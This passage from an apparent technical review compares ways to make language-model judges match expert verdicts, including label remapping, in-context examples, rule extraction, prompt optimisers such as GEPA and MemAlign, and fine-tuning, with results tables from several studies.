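*Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) describes a correction that Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2021. It measures how far the prompt itself pushes the model towards each verdict by giving the model the same prompt with an input that has no content. Suppose the model gives "accept" a 70% probability and "reject" 30% for a blank proposal, and 60% and 40% for a real one. Dividing the real figures by the blank ones gives 0.86 and 1.33, which rescale to 39% and 61%, so the verdict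 changes from "accept" to "reject". This method needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

The order of material in a prompt can still affect current models' judgements. Baig and colleagues swapped the two proposals in each comparison in TASTE, their benchmark of safety researchers' preferences. The swap changed Qwen3.7-Max's probabilities by 25 percentage points on average, but much of this was randomness, since asking again in the same order changed them by 16 points. For Claude Fable 5, both figures were 4 points. The test didn't measure the effect of reordering the examples in a prompt, which may be larger or smaller.

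### Similar examples compared with none

Ke and colleagues compared retrieval with a plain prompt on seven labelling tasks. Five professional annotators, who were not subject specialists, labelled each item independently. A model's label counted as correct if at least two annotators chose it, and an annotator's label counted as correct if at least one of the other four chose it too. DeepSeek-V3.1 labelled the texts and a version of Qwen3 labelled the images. The table shows accuracy.

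| Task | Categories | No examples | Similar examples | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding medical terms | 22 | 16% | 28% | 83% |
| Disease privacy | 2 | 92% | 92% | 94% |
| Billing situations | 31 | 80% | 89% | 95% |
| Social texts | 15 | 54% | 63% | 77% |
| Image attribution | 3 | 49% | 59% | 94% |
| Image classification | 24 | 40% | 55% | 84% |
| Match between image and text | 3 | 88% | 87% | 97% |
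| Average | | 60% | 68% | 89% |

Adding examples to the prompt raised accuracy by 9 to 14 points on five tasks and lowered it slightly on the two where the model was already about 90% accurate. Asking for step-by-step reasoning without any examples raised the average to 64%, so about half of the gain did not require past labels.

Agreement rose less when the researchers measured it with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges. On the six tasks where this measure applies, the average rose from 0.540 to 0.563. The researchers counted the model as a sixth annotator alongside five people. Ten of the 15 pairs among six annotators consist of two people, and the model can't affect their agreement, so the model's own agreement with the people must have risen by more than 0.023.

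The number of examples hardly mattered when Ke and colleagues varied it in a fuller version of their system, which also uses rules derived from the model's errors. Average accuracy on the four text tasks was 71.8% with two examples and between 70.7% and 71.6% at three other settings. Two other ways of retrieving the examples gave 70.8% and 71.5%.

### Examples and strictness

*UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy and colleagues, 2026) tested prompt examples in human-rights law. Two of the researchers, with backgrounds in human rights, political science and ethics, wrote 1,124 questions about the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and judged whether four models' answers respected those rights. Their agreement on a sample that both labelled was 0.80, measured by weighted kappa.

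Four language-model judges labelled the same answers, except the borderline ones, once with instructions alone and once with four of the experts' verdicts added. These examples included one clear and one borderline case each of acceptable and unacceptable answers. The researchers alternated acceptable and unacceptable examples to limit order effects. The kappas below are calculated from the published counts.

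| Judge | Kappa, instructions only | Kappa, four examples | Unacceptable answers caught, instructions only | Unacceptable answers caught, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.76 | 0.77 | 90% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 0.76 | 82% | 81% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.74 | 0.73 | 79% | 77% |
| Fanar | 0.34 | 0.51 | 26% | 45% |

Only Fanar, a Qatari model, gained much from the examples. Without them, it accepted 94% of the answers it judged, while the experts accepted 81% of those answers. With examples, it accepted 89%. Fanar's safety filter blocked about a third of the requests, so its results cover fewer answers than the other judges'.

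Raad and colleagues conclude that the examples mainly changed how strict the judges were. They checked this on 711 answers that the experts had labelled as partly acceptable, which the judges had to either accept or reject. Fanar accepted 91% of these without examples and 76% with them. GPT-4o-mini, the strictest judge, went from 38% to 41%. Grok moved away from the middle, rising from 53% to 59%. The examples narrowed the differences between the four judges, but the judges kept the same order from strictest to most lenient and still did not share one standard.

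### Translating labels without examples

If examples mainly correct how a judge uses its labels, simple arithmetic might have the same effect. Van den Burg and colleagues tested this on 29 tasks, such as grading summaries, translations and medical answers. They used three models from 2023 and 2024: Claude 3 Sonnet, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 70B. For each task, they used up to 100 items with human labels to learn a mapping from the model's labels to the human ones, then tested the mapping on up to 300 other items.

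To write this as a formula, let each row of a matrix Z stand for an item, with a 1 in the column for the label the model gave and 0 elsewhere. Let Y record the human labels in the same way. The method finds the matrix W that minimises

‖ZW − Y‖² + λ‖W‖²

and the solution is

W = (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹ ZᵀY

The constant λ is only 0.000001 and keeps the calculation possible when the model never uses one of the labels. ZᵀZ counts how often the model gave each label, and ZᵀY counts how often each model label went with each human label. Each entry in W is therefore almost exactly the share of items with a given model label that received a given human label. For a new item, the method looks up the model's label and returns the human label that most often went with it.

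Suppose a model calls 60 of 100 items "non-serious", and a nurse calls 45 of those 60 "not medical" and the other 15 "non-serious". The two entries in W are 0.75 and 0.25, so the map will change every later "non-serious" to "not medical". The models and a professional nurse disagreed similarly on one medical-safety task. The map raised Claude's agreement with the nurse from 5.6% to 79.9% without changing Claude's understanding of the answers.

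The researchers also tried in-context examples, one for each label, chosen from items on which the human evaluators agreed. These are Claude's average accuracies over the 29 tasks, calculated from the published results:

| | Without the map | With the map |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| One example per label | 52.9% | 62.8% |

The examples raised Mixtral's average by 1.1 points and lowered Llama's by 1.4. Claude's average rose slightly, but only because of one task, grading the fluency of summaries, where its accuracy rose from 4.5% to 35.6%. Without that task, the examples would have lowered Claude's average slightly.

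Van den Burg and colleagues report that the map improved agreement by an average of 142% across the three models. This figure isn't comparable to the 0.8 percentage points for examples because it averages relative gains, which divide the improvement by the starting accuracy and so become very large when a model starts near zero. For Claude, the map's average relative gain was 117%. On summary fluency, a rise from 4.5% to 79.7% counted as 1,672%, while on another task a rise from 83.6% to 85.4% counted as 2%. The fluency and nurse tasks account for almost nine-tenths of Claude's average, which would be about 14% without them. The map's median gain for Claude was 4.9 percentage points.

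Some of the gain may also have come from the mapping giving every item the most common human label. After mapping, the three models scored 79.7%, 79.7% and 80.2% on summary fluency, and 78.0%, 77.9% and 78.0% on a task about contradictions. Three such different models would be unlikely to get such similar scores by judging well. A mapping that always returned the same label would produce these results if people had given that label to about four-fifths of the items, and its kappa would be 0.

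The comparison with examples is also uneven, because the map could learn from 100 labelled items while the prompt included only one per label. On the nurse task, however, the map made a large difference with only one or two items per category. A map learned on one dataset also worked nearly as well on others that used the same scale, which suggests that it mostly corrected for how the model tends to use that scale. The map can't separate two proposals that the model gave the same label, because they will still share a label after mapping.

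### More examples, or the answer itself

One example per label may be too few. In *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o up to 128 examples, then asked it to rate 200 of Llama 3 70B's answers to school mathematics problems on a scale of 1 to 10. Each example contained another problem, Llama's answer, and a rating with reasons. A model, not an expert, had written the ratings and reasons without seeing any examples.

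Song and colleagues mainly measured consistency, meaning how often GPT-4o gave an answer the same rating in two separate runs. Consistency improved as they added examples, but hardly improved when they added only problems and answers without ratings, so the ratings and reasons seem to have mattered. Consistency is a weak test of a judge, though, since a judge that gave every answer a 7 would be perfectly consistent. The researchers also had GPT-4o compare the reasons it wrote with and without examples, and it chose those written with many examples, but neither test used human verdicts.

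The study does show that a long record in the prompt can make a model's ratings more consistent. This might be useful to a panel whose model gives the same proposal a 5 one day and an 8 the next. Song and colleagues note that such prompts are sensitive to which examples they contain and in what order. They drew random examples for each test item, which prevents one unlucky set from deciding the result but doesn't measure how much the choice and order of examples matter.

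Preiss and Yang (2026), in *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, helped the model more directly by giving it the experts' score for the paper it was judging. They used 98 health papers that a British university had assessed internally along the lines of the Research Excellence Framework, the UK's national assessment of university research. Two to four specialists had scored each paper from 1 to 4, and the researchers rounded the average. The experiment tested whether a relevant score in the prompt changes the model's judgement, not whether past reviews of other papers do.

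With the correct score in the prompt, Llama 3.1 405B's agreement with the specialists rose from 64% to 84%. The smallest gain, for an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, was from 49% to 55%. Preiss and Yang then supplied each of the four possible scores in turn. The model's final score matched the supplied one in only 32% of cases, which they take as evidence that models don't simply copy. A model that ignored the supplied score would match it 25% of the time, so the supplied scores had little influence on average. The papers' true scores were mostly close to 3. The models may have followed supplied scores only when they seemed plausible, which would explain why a correct score helped so much more than the 32% match rate suggests.

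The specialists' reasons were harder to convey. The generated reviews covered more than three-quarters of the specialists' points in favour of papers that a model had initially scored too low, but only about a fifth of their points against papers it had scored too high. Even when the supplied score had corrected the mark, the reviews covered just 24% of the points against the paper. The specialists often marked papers down for limited practical impact or international significance, and the reviews seldom mentioned either. Preiss and Yang used another language model to match these points, so the exact shares are uncertain.

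A funder could create the same kind of anchor by accident. If an applicant revises and resubmits a rejected proposal, retrieval will probably find the old version first, and its score may lower the new version's score before the model has considered the revisions.

### Automated review of conference papers

The AI Scientist, a system that carries out and writes up machine-learning research, uses a language-model judge to review its own papers. *The AI Scientist* (2024) reports that the first version of this judge used GPT-4o and one example review from ICLR's 2022 reviewing guidelines. The judge also criticised its own review five times and combined five separate reviews. It matched 70% of the decisions on 500 papers from ICLR 2022, with a balanced accuracy of 65%. *The AI Scientist* reports that adding the example improved accuracy. Since the judge saw the same example for every paper, it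 could learn from it what a good review looks like, but very little about how good a paper must be for ICLR to accept it.

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version that runs on OpenAI's o4-mini. This version follows the NeurIPS reviewing guidelines, writes five reviews and combines them into a decision. The paper's description of the method doesn't mention example reviews, so this version's accuracy isn't evidence that past reviews help. Its balanced accuracy was 69% on ICLR papers from 2017 to 2024. The human figure was 66%, but it comes from the two committees at NeurIPS 2021, which judged NeurIPS submissions rather than these ICLR papers. On ICLR papers from 2025, after the model's training data ended, this version also scored 66%.

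The judge and the NeurIPS committees made opposite errors, despite the similar totals. The judge accepted 45% of the papers that ICLR had rejected and turned down 17% of those it had accepted. The NeurIPS committees accepted 17% of each other's rejected papers and turned down about half of each other's accepted ones. ICLR accepted about 35% of the papers from 2017 to 2024 in this test, while the judge accepted about 58%. The judge's plain accuracy was 65%, the same as it would have been if it had rejected every paper. Past decisions could probably correct much of this leniency, since they show how selective the conference is, but Lu and colleagues did not test that.

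### Researchers' feedback in TASTE

TASTE is a harder test because the model has to choose between two research proposals, so becoming stricter or more lenient doesn't help. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models on its 92 pairs, giving each the scoring guide that the human researchers had used. Claude Fable 5 scored highest at 60%, followed by Kimi K3 at 59% and Grok 4.5 at 58%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest at 41%. Chance is 50%, and human researchers score an estimated 77%. With so few pairs, the standard error is about five points, so only Fable's score was more than two standard errors above chance, and only barely. Fable scored 48% with brief reasoning and 60% at its highest reasoning setting.

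Part of the gap came from different priorities. Baig and colleagues asked five of the models which proposal in each pair was more important and which was more novel. The models' own preferences correlated with their judgements of importance at 0.56 to 0.83, but the researchers' preferences correlated with those judgements at only 0.07 to 0.23. The researchers' preferences correlated more strongly with the models' judgements of novelty, at 0.36 to 0.51, while the models' own preferences were almost unrelated to them. The models could therefore identify some of what the researchers valued but gave it little weight, and past reviews ought to teach them to give it more.

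Baig and colleagues tried this as well. They divided the 45 research questions into sets of 30 for the prompt and 15 for testing. For each of the 30, the prompt contained the question, all three proposals, and the feedback of every researcher whose confidence was medium or strong. The feedback included scores, rankings and comments, both before and after discussion. The instructions told the model to learn which ideas the researchers rewarded and how harshly they scored. These are the accuracies with and without this record and the scoring guide:

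| Model | Neither | Guide only | Feedback only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 46% | 60% | 54% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46% | 51% | 35% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40% | 55% | 49% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 48% | 53% | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 59% | 65% | 66% |
| Average of all 19 models | 47% | 52% | 54% | 55% |

Adding feedback to the guide raised the scores of 12 models, lowered those of six and left one unchanged, with an average gain of about three points. This average is less reliable than it looks because all 19 models judged the same 92 pairs, so a few unusual pairs could shift many models' scores in the same direction. Kimi K3 scored 66%, above the benchmark's headline result of 60%, but this was the best of 76 combinations of model and prompt, so some of it is probably luck.

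The models' explanations suggest that they often used the feedback crudely. In one explanation, the model wrote that one researcher usually gave a 3, disliked projects built on synthetic data and liked measurements of real security flaws. It then chose the proposal that better fitted this profile. Baig and colleagues regard such reasoning as overfitting, in which the model learns quirks of the examples instead of general research judgement, so they used only the scoring guide for their main results.

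This is less clearly a mistake in TASTE itself, where the model was prompted to predict a named researcher's scores. If the researcher does dislike synthetic data, a good prediction should take that into account. But the same rule would fail on a proposal where synthetic data was the right choice, and would be of little use to a funder whose panel had changed.

### Why the results are mixed

Much of the variation depends on what was wrong with the judge to begin with. Fanar was far too lenient, and four examples partly corrected this. The other three judges in the same experiment were already close to the experts, perhaps because their training had covered the principles of human-rights law. A model can't learn from general training how a particular company separates its 31 billing categories, and retrieved examples raised accuracy on that task by almost ten points. A funding panel's standard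 probably lies between these cases, because much of it is common to science and some of it is specific to the panel.

The choice of examples could also explain some of the differences. Van den Burg and colleagues showed one item per label, each one that people agreed on, and such clear cases give little information about the boundaries between labels. Raad and colleagues included borderline cases, while Ke and colleagues used items similar to the one being judged. Both groups found larger gains, at least for some judges. But the tasks and models also differed, and no experiment compared all three ways of choosing examples.

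Wei, Holt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that models learn to imitate verdicts without the reasoning behind them because conference reviews seldom state why a reviewer changed a score, which part of the authors' reply settled a concern, or which remaining problem decided the outcome. Preiss and Yang's results fit this, since a bare score changed the model's mark more readily than it led the model to raise the specialists' criticisms. TASTE is a partial counterexample. Its prompts included comments and showed how scores changed after discussion, yet the models still relied on rough profiles of each researcher. The prompts did not include the discussions themselves, so a fuller record might have worked better.

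Before choosing a remedy, a panel could run the zero-shot judge on 40 past proposals and compare its scores with the panel's own. If only the scale is off, simple arithmetic will correct it and examples may add nothing. If the ranking is wrong, the examples would have to teach the model what the panel values. Of the experiments in this section, TASTE tests most directly whether examples can do that, and its average gain of three points is smaller than the standard error of a single model's score.

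## Experiments that turn past reviews into written guidance

A panel can have a model work out the panel's standard from past reviews once and write it down as rules, which are then added to the judge's instructions. When the reviews themselves go into the prompt, the judge has to work out the standard again for every proposal. The rules are also much shorter than the reviews, and panel members can read them and delete any they disagree with.

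### How a model extracts rules

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Give a model a batch of past reviews and ask it to propose general rules that would explain the verdicts.
2. Merge rules that mean the same thing.
3. Check each rule against reviews that the model hadn't seen when it wrote the rule, and drop rules that don't predict the verdicts.
4. Add the remaining rules to the judge's instructions.

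Suppose the funding panel marked down one proposal for its small sample and another for having no plan to recruit patients, and praised a third because the team already had its data. A model might conclude that the panel gives low scores unless a proposal shows how the team will get enough data. This rule is plausible, but it is based on only three proposals, and the panel may have given high scores to dozens of others that did not show this. The third step should catch such a mistake.

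*Towards Spec Learning* (Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka, 2026) automated all four steps, using about 20 pairs of answers with the better answer already marked. In one test, a judge counted how many of the resulting rules each answer satisfied and chose the answer with more. Its accuracy on new pairs averaged 80.6% across five datasets, compared with 77.3% for the same judge without rules. On therapy responses with clinical ratings, accuracy rose from 92% to 96%. But the overall gain depended on a dataset about secure computer code, where accuracy rose from 45.0% to 66.7%. Excluding that dataset, the average fell from 85.3% to 84.1%. Without rules, the judge picked the secure code no more often than chance, so it was probably using the wrong criteria until the rules directed it to security flaws.

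### Searching for better instructions

A prompt optimiser goes further and improves the judge's instructions by trial and error, using the experts' verdicts to measure progress. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a widely used one. For the funding panel, it would work like this:

1. Divide the past reviews into a learning set and a comparison set.
2. Have the judge score a few proposals from the learning set, and put its scores and reasoning next to the panel's.
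3. Ask a model to explain the judge's errors and rewrite the instructions.
4. Try the new instructions on the same few proposals. If they do better, run them on the whole comparison set and add them to a pool.
5. Pick instructions from the pool to rewrite next, and repeat until the budget runs out. The instructions with the best average on the comparison set win.

GEPA can rewrite a version of the instructions even if another version has a better average score. Suppose version A gets proposals 1 and 2 right, version B gets only proposal 3 right, and version C gets only proposal 2 right. GEPA drops C, because A does at least as well on every proposal, but keeps B, which may contain a useful rule that A lacks. It is then twice as likely to rewrite A as B, because A is best on two proposals and B on one.

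Agrawal and colleagues note that GEPA can also use graders' written explanations to diagnose errors, so past reviews that give reasons suit it well. In their tests, GEPA outperformed a reinforcement-learning method by 6% on average, with up to 35 times fewer trial runs. The tests covered tasks such as mathematics and answering questions from several documents, but not reproducing experts' verdicts.

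SIMBA is another optimiser in DSPy, an open-source library for building systems out of language models. By default it takes 32 labelled items at a time, runs the judge on each six times, and looks for items on which some attempts score much better than others. It then either writes a rule based on those attempts or adds a successful attempt to the prompt as an example. Because it looks for variation between attempts, SIMBA gives low priority to items that the judge gets wrong in the same way every time, as a uniformly lenient judge would. It also chooses the final prompt by scores on the training items, so a panel would need other reviews to test the result.

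*WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz et al., 2025) used GEPA to match a judge to clinicians' verdicts. Two clinicians compared 298 passages from doctor–patient conversations with automatic transcripts. They marked whether the transcription errors in each passage would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition and, if so, whether the clinical impact was minimal or significant. They agreed on 79% of the passages, with a kappa of 0.54, then met to settle the rest. GEPA tuned the judge, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 248 of the passages. On the other 50, the judge matched 90% of the settled labels, with a kappa of 0.816.

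The judge's much higher kappa isn't comparable with the clinicians', because theirs measures agreement between two people working alone, while the judge's measures agreement with their joint decision. Suppose the clinicians kept every label they had agreed on and settled each disagreement in favour of one of them. On average, each clinician would then have matched the settled labels about 89.5% of the time (79% plus half of the remaining 21%). The judge, at 90%, therefore did about as well as a single clinician. The 90% measures only the finished judge, so it doesn't show how much GEPA contributed.

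Repeatedly revising a prompt against the same labels can overfit the prompt to them. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), researchers labelled 540 model outputs for faithfulness and revised a judge's prompt until DeepSeek V4 Pro followed their labels more closely. On 108 other outputs, DeepSeek's agreement with the labels (weighted kappa) dropped from 0.555 to 0.350, while Kimi's kappa with the same prompt hardly changed, from 0.712 to 0.711. The revisions had apparently corrected DeepSeek's mistakes on the 540 outputs without making it a better judge.

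### MemAlign

*MemAlign* (2026) describes a system that combines rules with individual cases. Databricks, a data and AI software company, built it for businesses whose specialists disagree with a general-purpose judge. In one example, a judge approves a database query because the code is correct, but the business's expert rejects it because it reads raw tables instead of the certified version of the data.

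MemAlign turns the expert's comment into a general rule, such as always preferring the certified version, and puts it in one store. A second store holds individual cases, especially those the judge got wrong. For each new item, the system retrieves the five most similar cases and gives them to the judge along with all the rules. If the experts change their minds, they can delete or replace old records.

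*Judge Alignment*, from the documentation for MLflow, the open-source toolkit that includes MemAlign, calls for at least ten items with both the judge's verdict and an expert's. It recommends that at least 30% of the items be positive and at least 30% negative. To follow this recommendation, a panel that had funded 20 of its 200 proposals could use at most 66 of them, and that selection would overstate how often the panel funds proposals.

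Databricks tested MemAlign against GEPA, SIMBA and a third optimiser, MIPROv2, on five kinds of judgement. These included whether answers were correct, whether medical answers were safe, and how well answers met ten narrow criteria, such as the use of humour. The judge ran on GPT-4.1-mini and learned from up to 50 examples. The first two rows show averages across the ten criteria.

| | MemAlign | Prompt optimisers |
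|---|---|---|
| Cost of adapting the judge | $0.03 | $1 to $5 |
| Time to adapt it | about 40 seconds | 9 to 85 minutes |
| Extra time per judgement afterwards | up to 1 second | none |

On new items, MemAlign did better than the optimisers at judging correctness and about as well on the other four kinds of judgement. On the items it had learned from, it often exceeded 90% accuracy, while the optimisers often levelled off between 70% and 90%. This second result is weaker evidence of good judgement, because retrieval can give the judge the expert's verdict on the item it is judging.

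Databricks removed each store in turn to test whether it mattered, using one of the narrow criteria (whether an answer interpreted technical terms correctly). Agreement fell both times. On the same criterion, written feedback was slightly more useful than bare labels when there were five or fewer examples, but the difference shrank with more examples. A panel that can review only five more proposals should therefore write down its reasons, though one that already has 200 bare scores may have lost little by not doing so.

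The savings in time and money are large enough to be convincing, but the evidence on agreement with experts is weaker. GPT-4, not human experts, wrote the verdicts for the ten narrow criteria. Medical experts did label the medical dataset, which came from the health app company Flo Health, but MemAlign only roughly tied with the optimisers on it. GEPA ran on its lightest budget setting, so a longer search might have done better. Databricks also ran the comparison itself, on a product it was promoting. In a later post, Databricks cautions that a system can learn the wrong lessons from poor records and that retrieval becomes harder as the store grows.

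### Grading data-science notebooks

In *Using MemAlign to Improve Evaluation of Traditional Machine Learning in Genie Code*, Nosov, Martinović and colleagues at Databricks also tested MemAlign against human experts. They had the company's coding assistant write 50 notebooks, which are documents that combine code, its results and explanations. Experts scored each notebook from 1 to 3 on up to nine dimensions and briefly justified each score. The judge used the same scoring guide as the experts. The researchers divided the notebooks into four groups and tested the judge on each group after it had learned from the other three.

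The original judge was too generous and differed most from the experts on model training. These are its average errors on the three dimensions that improved significantly:

| Dimension | Original judge | With rules and cases | With rules only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | 0.680 | 0.180 | 0.260 |
| Use of the trained model | 0.562 | 0.125 | about 0.27 |
| Handling of missing data | 0.474 | 0.053 | 0.455 |

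The other six dimensions showed no significant improvement. Four of the nine had started with errors of 0.10 or less, which left little to correct. On data exploration, the error rose from 0.407 to about 0.54, though the uncertainty was large enough that the error may have fallen slightly. The experts had disagreed most on this dimension, so the judge had no consistent standard to learn.

Removing the retrieved cases made the judge worse on almost every dimension. Nosov and colleagues had expected the cases to confuse it, because 50 notebooks seemed too few to contain close matches. The rules alone didn't make the judge more accurate on the handling of missing data, and they raised its error on the logging of experiments, where it had already been accurate, from 0.062 to 0.396. A rule written to correct one mistake can evidently make a judge overcorrect on notebooks where it wasn't making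 that mistake.

The improvements are large, but some are based on few notebooks. Experts scored the handling of missing data only when data were missing, and the rounded errors are possible only if there were 19 or 38 such notebooks. With 19, the 89% reduction would mean that the total error fell from nine points to one. The study also measures only the distance between the model's scores and the experts', so we can't tell how much of the gain came from marking every notebook lower and how much from recognising which ones were bad.

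### Guidance distilled from conference reviews

Li, Ishibashi and Oyamada (July 2026), who had no product to sell, reported much less encouraging results in *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review*. They had three openly available models score 1,500 ICLR 2024 submissions on a scale from 1 to 10, then measured each model's root mean squared error against the average of the human reviewers' scores.

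To produce guidance, they graded past reviews on length, timing, use of references and consistency between text and scores. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 30 reviews with top grades and asked it to describe what reviewers looked for in good and bad papers, then did the same with 30 reviews with poor grades. In another version, the judge had to add or subtract a point for each item on a checklist. They also tried NeurIPS's official guidelines for human reviewers, first verbatim and then rewritten by ChatGPT as a list of instructions.

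| Model | No guidance | From good reviews | From poor reviews | Checklist from good reviews | Official NeurIPS guidelines | NeurIPS guidelines, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.06 | 3.22 | 3.14 | 4.42 | 2.07 | 3.08 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 3.86 | 3.13 | 3.06 | 4.26 | 2.72 | 3.18 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.58 | 3.48 | 3.69 | 4.57 | 2.51 | 3.32 |

Guidance from good reviews clearly helped DeepSeek, slightly helped one Qwen model, and hurt the other. The official NeurIPS guidelines worked better for all three.

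All of these errors are large. According to *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026), about 30% of ICLR 2026 decisions would have flipped if one randomly chosen reviewer of each paper had changed their rating by one level. One level is two points, so with about four reviews per paper, this would have moved a paper's average by only half a point.

A judge that ignored the papers and always guessed the average score would have done better than any of these models. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026) lists 22,245 individual scores from ICLR 2024. Their mean is 5.4 and their variance is 2.81. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) puts the reliability of a single ICLR 2025 review at 0.327, with about four reviews per paper. If reviewers agreed equally well in 2024, the variance of the papers' average scores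 was

2.81 × (0.327 + 0.673 / 4) = 1.39

Averaging four reviewers' scores reduces only the variance they don't share, dividing it by four. Guessing 5.4 every time gives an error of about 1.2 (the square root of 1.39), while the lowest error in the table is 2.07.

This means the table can't show whether any of the guidance improved the models' judgement. The NeurIPS guidelines may only have made the models stricter, as happened when Qin and colleagues told DeepSeek to be selective. The models may still have learned something about the papers, since a judge that scores every paper too high can still rank them well.

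The results for the rewritten guidelines support this suspicion. These guidelines kept the main criteria, such as originality and clarity, but lost most of their lead over the guidance from good reviews, doing slightly better for the two Qwen models and slightly worse for DeepSeek. In a sample review based on the official text, the model criticised a paper for lacking a limitations section, error bars and a discussion of social impact. A long list of formal requirements gives a lenient model more faults to find, which would bring its scores closer to the human ones even if human reviewers cared about other things.

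Guidance from poor reviews did slightly better than guidance from good ones for two of the models and worse for the third. The grading may have been at fault, since a review can be long and on time without being perceptive. But the two sets of guidance were also very similar. Both favoured novelty, clear writing, strong comparisons with rival methods, and tests of each component, which any current model can already list as things reviewers value. Gemini worked from the reviews alone, so its guidance could cover which faults reviewers mention but not how serious a fault has to be to get a paper rejected.

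The checklists did worst, probably because of how the answers were combined. The judge answered ten questions about strengths and ten about weaknesses, then converted the total from a range of −10 to 10 into a score from 1 to 10. Each answer therefore moved the score by 0.45 points, so a paper whose results didn't support its main claim would lose no more for that than for a less serious fault. A model that readily agrees that a problem is important and the writing is clear will also give most papers high scores.

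Counting satisfied rules worked better in the experiment by Krishnan and colleagues, where the judge only had to choose between two answers. A judge that is too generous raises both counts, so it can still pick the better answer. A funding panel with a checklist should therefore use it to rank proposals, and use its past decisions to set the scores or the cut-off.

The contrast with MemAlign probably stems more from the method than from the use of written rules. MemAlign learns from items that both the judge and an expert have assessed, so its rules can address the judge's mistakes, and it supplies similar cases alongside the rules. Li and colleagues extracted a general description of reviewers' habits without checking what the models were getting wrong. The tasks also differ, since how a notebook handles missing data is a narrower question than a paper's overall merit.

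### Experts revising the rules

Experts could also correct the rules themselves. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of doing this with a codebook, a written guide to what each label means and when to use it. Two specialists in mathematics education had written the codebook to classify what tutors do in online lessons. It defined 29 teaching moves, and the experts could also leave an utterance unlabelled.

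Six models from different companies used an early version of the codebook to label 6,595 utterances. The researchers looked for utterances on which the models disagreed, since these might reveal gaps in the rules. The experts then helped revise the codebook in one of three ways. They edited changes that a model had proposed, answered a model's questions about unclear distinctions, or labelled 120 difficult utterances and explained each label. In the last two cases, a model turned their answers or explanations into new rules. The table shows how well the six models' combined labels matched the experts' labels on 4,032 other utterances with the best version of each method.

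| Codebook | Time per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | | 53.4% |
| Revised by a model alone | none | 53.1% |
| Experts edited the model's revisions | 0.9 hours | 53.7% |
| Experts answered questions | 3.0 hours | 60.5% |
| Experts labelled hard cases and gave reasons | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Experts' own final version | about 300 hours | 57.8% |

Editing the rules directly barely helped, while explaining 120 verdicts produced a better codebook than the one the experts had written over six months. The table overstates the time saving. The 300 hours is a rough estimate for the whole project, including thousands of labels, and the experts had finished that work before trying the three methods, so they brought six months of practice to their three hours. They also labelled cases last, after practising with the other two methods. Their labels led to changes in 24 entries, compared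 with the 12 they had edited directly. The study covers only one project and two experts.

The model's own revisions failed because, when a case could fall under either of two labels, the model didn't know which one the experts would choose. It could therefore make the rule clearer without matching their choice. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested this by having a model rewrite the parts of a scoring guide on which five language-model judges disagreed most, without seeing any human verdicts. On news summaries, agreement among the judges rose from 0.577 to 0.646, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, but their rank correlation with experts changed by −0.007, which is indistinguishable from zero. On medical conversations and general dialogue, the rewriting had no clear effect on the judges' agreement with each other or with experts. A panel of experts could easily mistake rising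 agreement among its model judges for progress towards its own standard.

### What experts can and can't put into rules

Written rules are attractive mainly because experts can inspect them. Li and colleagues obtained guidance from good reviews, including the observation that reviewers often read missing citations as "an attempt to hide a lack of novelty". A panel might consider this unfair to authors from small institutions or neighbouring fields, and could delete it in seconds. The same assumption would be much harder to find in 200 reviews or in the weights of a fine-tuned model. Rules can also expose a conflict within the panel. If one rule rewards novelty and another rewards feasibility, members can discuss which should take priority.

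However, the experiment with tutors suggests that experts are better at spotting a bad rule than at supplying a missing one. Reading a rule about a teaching move doesn't bring to mind the cases it will get wrong, but when the experts saw such a case, they could judge it and explain their judgement. Similarly, in the attempts to imitate individual experts, described below, the criteria that experts stated for themselves didn't help the model predict their verdicts.

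Some judgements may also be impossible to write down. Krishnan and colleagues found that rules scored only 0.55 on a large collection of preferences about general helpfulness, where 0.5 is chance, while fine-tuning scored 0.70. They attribute the rules' low score to preferences too varied to fit into a short list, though the fine-tuned model also learned from about 50 times as many pairs. The notebook study is a fairer comparison, because the rules and the cases came from the same experts' feedback. On the handling of missing data, the rules alone did not help, and adding the cases removed almost all of the error. The experts' verdicts on particular notebooks therefore contained information that was missing from MemAlign's rules, even though the experts had justified every score in writing.

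## Experiments that train models on records of reviews and decisions

A fine-tuned model learns directly from the verdicts, so it can pick up patterns that the panel has never noticed. But nobody can read what the model has learned, and some of those patterns may be unrelated to quality.

### How training on verdicts works

Supervised fine-tuning starts from pairs of an item x and its recorded verdict y. It adjusts the model's weights, θ, to make this loss as small as possible:

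L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

N is the number of pairs, and p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability the model assigns to the recorded verdict on item i. If the funding panel rejected a proposal and the model gave "reject" a probability of 0.25, that proposal adds 1.39 to the sum. If training raises the probability to 0.8, the proposal adds only 0.22.

When the record is a written review, the loss adds up the negative log-probability of each word given the words before it. A 500-word review therefore contributes hundreds of terms. Most of them train the model to write like a reviewer, and only a few concern the paper's quality.

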